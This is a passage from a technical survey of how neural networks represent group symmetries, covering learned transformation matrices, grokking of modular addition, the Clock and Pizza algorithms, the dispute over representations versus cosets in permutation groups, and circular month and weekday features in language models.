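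The methods that learn their matrices were less reliable on new data. On the arrow, the method of Quessard and colleagues learned the rotation but not the colour. Tonnaer and colleagues couldn't get reasonable results from Forward-VAE on any of their datasets, although it scored 0.012 in the grid world its inventors designed it for. So success in one small world is weak evidence that a training method works in general.

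### Symmetric objects and distributed operators

The topological objection by Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny, described earlier, is that no continuous encoder can have a part that records only the transformation, because some images look the same after being transformed. Whether this is a problem in practice depends on how a training method sets up its features.

Tonnaer and colleagues force the features for rotation onto a circle of fixed radius. If an object on the turntable looks the same from every side, its 72 photographs are nearly identical, but their labels require 72 different points on the circle. No encoder can satisfy this requirement. This may be one reason their method scored worse on the photographs than on the rendered airplanes, which don't have this symmetry, though photographs are also harder in other ways.

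The encoders of Worrall et al. and Keurti et al. don't fix the radius, so they can place a perfectly round object at the centre of the plane, where a rotation has no effect. The pose features then also contain information about shape, as in the earlier example of three pixels in a ring. The definition by Higgins et al. allows this.

Bouchacourt and colleagues use a looser definition that does not require a split. It allows a transformation to have a *distributed* operator, which changes all the features at once. The matrix that cycles the four edge detectors is a simple example.

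Without a split, the matrices in two of the experiments above still described the ball's movements but mixed the features. This happened when Caselles-Dupré and colleagues let Forward-VAE learn every entry of its matrices, and when Quessard and colleagues left out their penalty. Quessard and colleagues also compared how well different networks predicted long sequences of moves on a $5 \times 5$ grid. The mixed matrices did better than a network without group structure, which encoded and decoded the image again at every step. Matrices trained with the penalty did better still, probably because they came closer to obeying the group's rules, such as returning to the start after five steps.

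Distributed operators are therefore good enough for prediction, and a split makes the features easier to interpret and can improve the predictions somewhat.

### Discovering the group from data

The methods of Quessard and colleagues and of Keurti and colleagues discover part of the group's structure without prior information that the grid wraps around or that turns about different axes belong together. But they still need a record of the agent's actions. *Equivariance by Contrast*, the 2025 method mentioned earlier, works without a description of the transformation, but it needs information about which samples underwent the same one.

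In the studies described here, models trained on real images were given more information than those trained on toy images. The toy images, used by Quessard and colleagues and by Keurti and colleagues, were simple shapes and rendered objects. The experiments with brain scans and turntable photographs relied on the true transformation for each training pair. Jin and colleagues call this a limitation of their method and leave training with fewer or no labels to future work.

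Part of the difficulty is computational. In Quessard and colleagues' method, the number of rotations in each matrix grows with the square of the number of features. With 1,000 features, each action would require learning about 500,000 angles.

Larger worlds also may not have a simple group to discover. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues consider adding a second object to the grid world. Far from this object, the ball moves as before, but next to it some moves no longer have their usual effect, so the symmetries hold only locally. They suggest starting from these local symmetries and learning features that are approximately disentangled.

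## How networks represent inputs that are themselves group-structured

Sometimes a network's input is itself an element of a group, such as a number to add modulo $p$, a permutation to compose with another, or a day of the week. Combining such an input with a fixed group element is a group action that changes the correct answer in a known way. These tasks are good tests of the theory because a researcher can list every possible input.

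### Adding numbers on a circle

In addition modulo $p$, a network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ and gives a score $F$ to every possible answer $c$. Adding $s$ to $a$ adds $s$ to the correct answer, so an equivariant network satisfies

$$F(c+s \mid a+s,\, b) = F(c \mid a, b),$$

and the same holds for $b$. If the features of a number change linearly under these shifts, then for odd $p$ they must consist of the constants and rotating planes listed earlier for cyclic groups. In a plane of frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$, as a column did in the grid world. The addition formulas then combine the two inputs:

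$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

A linear step turns these two numbers into a score for each $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

If $p$ is prime and $k$ is not a multiple of $p$, the score reaches 1 only for $c = a + b$ modulo $p$.

For example, let $p = 7$, $a = 5$ and $b = 4$, so the answer is 2. At frequency 1, the features of 5 are $(-0.22, -0.97)$ and those of 4 are $(-0.90, -0.43)$. The formulas give $(-0.22, 0.97)$, which are the features of 2. The scores at all three frequencies are as follows.

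| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Any single frequency is enough to identify the correct answer, but summing several widens its margin over the wrong answers. This matters more when $p$ is large. With $p = 113$ and frequency 1 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so a little noise could change the result.

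Group theory doesn't require a network to work this way. A layer with one unit for each number would also transform linearly, and a network could memorise the addition table.

### A transformer trained on addition modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113. The network soon fitted the training pairs perfectly but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

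Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were significant in the features of the individual numbers, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 were well described by products and squares of sines and cosines at one frequency, which are the products that the addition formulas use. A sum of cosine scores like those in the table, with fitted weights, explained 95% of the variance in the network's outputs.

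Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network depended on these frequencies. Removing any one of the five from the outputs made performance clearly worse. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the other components were mostly noise. This is strong evidence that the network uses these frequencies, because removing a circle that merely appeared in the activations would not hurt performance.

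The same test explains the timing of the sudden improvement. Until about pass 1,400, the network fitted the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes, it relied on them increasingly, but its performance on unseen pairs barely changed. That performance improved only when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats grokking as the setting where researchers have most fully demonstrated this way of tracking a mechanism during training.

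### Another algorithm on the same circles

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method above the Clock algorithm and describes a rival that starts from the same circles. The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the points for $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\cdot\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The second factor gives a direction that depends only on the sum. For $p = 7$ and frequency 1, the midpoint of 5 and 4 lies at an angle of 231 degrees and the midpoint of 1 and 1 at 51 degrees. Both pairs sum to 2 modulo 7, so their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each of the seven possible sums has its own line. A network can find the line using only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily, whereas the Clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs.

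When $a$ increases by one and $b$ decreases by one, the Clock scores stay the same, but the midpoint in the Pizza algorithm moves along its line. The midpoint comes close to the centre when $a$ and $b$ are almost opposite each other. Finding circles in a network's features therefore isn't enough to tell how the network adds.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and Pizza methods are versions of one algorithm. In a Pizza network for addition modulo 59, units of frequency 15 peak at numbers about $59/15 \approx 3.93$ apart, so a unit that responds strongly to $a$ also responds strongly to $a \pm 4$. Such a unit roughly indicates a remainder modulo 4. Units of other frequencies indicate other remainders, and together these narrow down the answer, much as the remainders modulo 3 and 4 determine a number modulo 12. The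 paper finds the same pattern in a Clock network. This describes well what the units in both networks have in common, but the networks still combine their inputs differently.

### Composing permutations with matrices

The cyclic case generalises to any finite group. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks represent group elements $a$ and $b$ by the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ of an irreducible linear group representation, multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$, and score each answer $c$ by the trace

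$$\operatorname{tr}\rho(abc^{-1}).$$

The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, is largest when the matrix is the identity, and this happens when $c = ab$. For a cyclic group, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so modular addition is a special case.

Their main example was $S_5$, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. Order matters in this group, and $ab$ means applying $b$ first. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) lists its seven irreducible linear group representations, which have dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The two of dimension 1 are the trivial representation and the *sign*, which is 1 for a permutation that takes an even number of swaps and −1 for one that takes an odd number. The *standard* representation, of dimension 4, comes from permuting five coordinates and leaving out the direction in which all five are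 equal. Its trace for $abc^{-1}$ is the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place, minus one. The correct answer therefore scores 4, and an answer that agrees with it on three objects scores 2.

Chughtai and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units on $S_5$. Seven units carried only the sign representation, 119 carried only the standard representation, and two never fired. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the outputs. They could recover the matrices $\rho(ab)$ almost exactly by changing the basis of the hidden features. Removing the standard part of $\rho(ab)$ raised the loss from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that depended on $a$ or $b$ alone had no effect.

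Similar results held for six other groups. However, networks that differed only in their random starting weights often learned different irreducible representations. Across 50 runs on $S_5$, the sign and standard representations were the most common, and the six-dimensional one never appeared.

### The coset explanation

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same architecture on $S_5$ and $S_6$ but reached a different conclusion. A *subgroup* is a subset that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations in $S_5$ that leave object 5 in place. The *cosets* of this subgroup are the sets of permutations that send 5 to 1, to 2, and so on. They found that, for almost every hidden unit, the input from each permutation was nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup.

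One kind of unit checks whether the product $ab$ sends object 5 to object 1. The product does this exactly when $b$ sends 5 to some object $j$ and $a$ sends $j$ to 1. The unit assigns a value to each object.

| Object | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The unit adds the value of the object that $a$ sends to 1 and subtracts the value of the object that 5 is sent to by $b$. If these are the same object, the result is 0. If they are objects 1 and 4, for example, whose values are 4 and $-2$, the result is $4 - (-2) = 6$, and the unit fires. A ReLU unit also outputs 0 for negative results, so the network needs a second unit with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of objects, identify the permutation.

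Stander and colleagues tested this account by changing 128 trained networks. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if the units check whether two values cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one unit compute what would otherwise take two, lowered the loss even though the networks had been trained with ReLU.

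### The dispute over matrix multiplication

Both teams agreed that individual units concentrate on particular irreducible representations of the group and that the outputs follow the traces of these representations. They disagreed about whether the networks multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of this except in the one-dimensional sign representation, and argued that the outputs match the traces because the networks count the cosets that $ab$ and $c$ share. For the standard representation, the trace equals such a count minus one, so the outputs are consistent with both explanations.

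The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues recovered don't settle the question either. The answers to the 25 tests "does $ab$ send $i$ to $j$?" are the entries of the permutation matrix of $ab$, and that matrix contains the standard representation. A researcher could therefore recover $\rho(ab)$ from a network that only compares cosets.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proposed an explanation that includes both observations. They found that the weights use a small set of vectors that the irreducible representation permutes. For the standard representation of $S_5$, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A unit's input from a permutation $x$ has the form

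$$b^{\mathsf T}\rho(x)\,a,$$

where $b$ is one of the five vectors and $a$ is a fixed vector. (These are not the group elements $a$ and $b$ from before.) As $x$ varies, $\rho(x)^{\mathsf T}b$ takes only five values, so the input is constant on cosets. It is also a combination of the entries of $\rho(x)$, so it involves only one irreducible representation. Conversely, any function with both properties has this form. The coset account alone doesn't explain why the five values in the table above sum to zero. If they didn't, the unit's input would also contain the trivial representation.

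This account also explains a puzzle from the earlier work. $S_5$ has two irreducible representations of dimension 4, and networks learn the standard one much more often. The smallest set of vectors that the standard representation permutes has five members, while the smallest set for the other has ten, so a complete circuit needs 25 units for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of 100 networks trained on $S_5$. Each proof builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Proofs based on the new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. Proofs based on the coset explanation gave no useful guarantee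 for any network, which is only weak evidence against that explanation, since a better proof might exist. They also repeated the 2023 interventions on a network for which they knew the coset explanation was wrong, and the results went in the same direction as the original ones. Interventions like these can therefore refute an explanation more easily than they can confirm it.

Wu and colleagues say they understand only about half of their networks. In many of the others, $a$ varies between units that should share it, or some pairs of vectors are missing.

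Theory now supports part of this picture. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks that square the input to each hidden unit. Under a mathematical model of training, they proved that each unit almost surely ends up with a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate, and that the unit's coefficients form rank-one matrices, which is the algebraic form of $b^{\mathsf T}\rho(x)a$. The theorem doesn't require $b$ to belong to a small permuted set, so it doesn't establish the coset pattern. It also assumes squared activations and training on the whole composition table, whereas the networks in the dispute used ReLU and were trained on only part of the table.

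### Circles for weekdays and months in language models

Language models also have circular features, even without being trained specifically on modular addition. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar sparse autoencoder directions and looked at the activations each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and the larger Mistral 7B, they found groups that arrange the weekdays or the months in order around a circle.

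They then gave models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does little better than chance, so a model can have a circle that it can't use for this task.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues tested whether later layers use the circle. They fitted a linear map from the activations at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle, moved that point to another day's position, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. In Mistral, they also moved the point off the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the point's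 angle.

These results show that the models read the starting day or month from the circle, but not that they add by rotating it. A model could instead convert the month to a number after reading it and add in some other way.

### Circles from the statistics of text

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why circles appear even in models that can't do the arithmetic. How often two months occur near each other in text depends mostly on the time between them, so January and March are about as closely associated as June and August. Shifting every month by the same amount therefore leaves these statistics nearly unchanged.

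Simple word-embedding models learn one vector per word from such statistics. Roughly, they take the table of associations between words, find its eigenvectors, and scale each by the square root of its eigenvalue. If a table is unchanged by cyclic shifts, its eigenvectors are waves around the cycle. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.4 with its neighbours and 0.1 with the opposite season:

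$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&0.4&0.1&0.4\\ 0.4&1&0.4&0.1\\ 0.1&0.4&1&0.4\\ 0.4&0.1&0.4&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The constant vector has eigenvalue 1.9, but its entries are the same for all seasons, so it doesn't distinguish them. The two waves of frequency 1 have eigenvalue $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, and the alternating wave has eigenvalue $1 - 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.3$. The seasons therefore differ most in the plane of frequency 1, where they lie on a circle.

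Word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the features of larger language models both matched these predictions for the months. The months still formed a circle when Karkada and colleagues removed all the associations between months from the table. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and their associations with the months are enough to recover the order. The proofs cover only word embeddings, so the match with large language models is an empirical finding.

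In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to all finite and compact groups. They prove that if the statistics of a family of words are invariant under a group, the words' embeddings consist of matrix entries of the group's irreducible representations. This again gives the circle for the months, and for objects in the night sky it gives a spherical arrangement that researchers had already found in large language models.

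In text, neighbouring months have similar associations, which leads to low frequencies. Addition modulo a prime doesn't favour low frequencies, because multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant preserves addition but changes the frequencies. This is consistent with the seemingly arbitrary frequencies that Nanda et al. found in their transformer. He et al. prove that, in their setting, each unit is equally likely to end up with any non-trivial frequency.

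### How Llama adds months

Language models also use circles to represent ordinary numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They described each number by its position on a line and on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100, which they call a generalised helix. In GPT-J, replacing the activation for a wrong number with the fitted helix of the right one raised the score of the correct sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for replacing the whole activation and 6.13 for using the same number of principal components. The helix did worse than principal components on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it probably doesn't capture everything the model encodes about numbers.

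Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B uses these number circles to add months too. Asked for the month six months after August, the model computes $6 + 8 = 14$ and then converts 14 to February. The circle of twelve months is present at the word "August". At the end of the question, layer 18 combines the two inputs, but the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25.

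Their most direct evidence comes from moving activations between questions. Copying the relevant part of the activation for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February. Copying from the month question into an addition problem tended to make it answer 14. The copied activations also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. A circle of period 12 can't distinguish them because they occupy the same point on it.

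The addition depends heavily on 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2% of the units in that layer's feed-forward part. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other units in that part reduced it only to 86%. The 28 units fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and each group computes the sum on its own circle. Each unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. On the questions about months, days and hours, the first sum carries one number and the second carries the other in about 17 of the 28 units, which gives the kind of product that the addition formulas need.

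The results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who intervened on the starting day or month rather than the sum. In Llama, the month circle seems to store the input, while the number circles seem to carry out the addition. This evidence comes from one model and from questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the number circles tenfold to steer the model's answers reliably, so other features may contribute. They also leave open how the model converts 14 to February.
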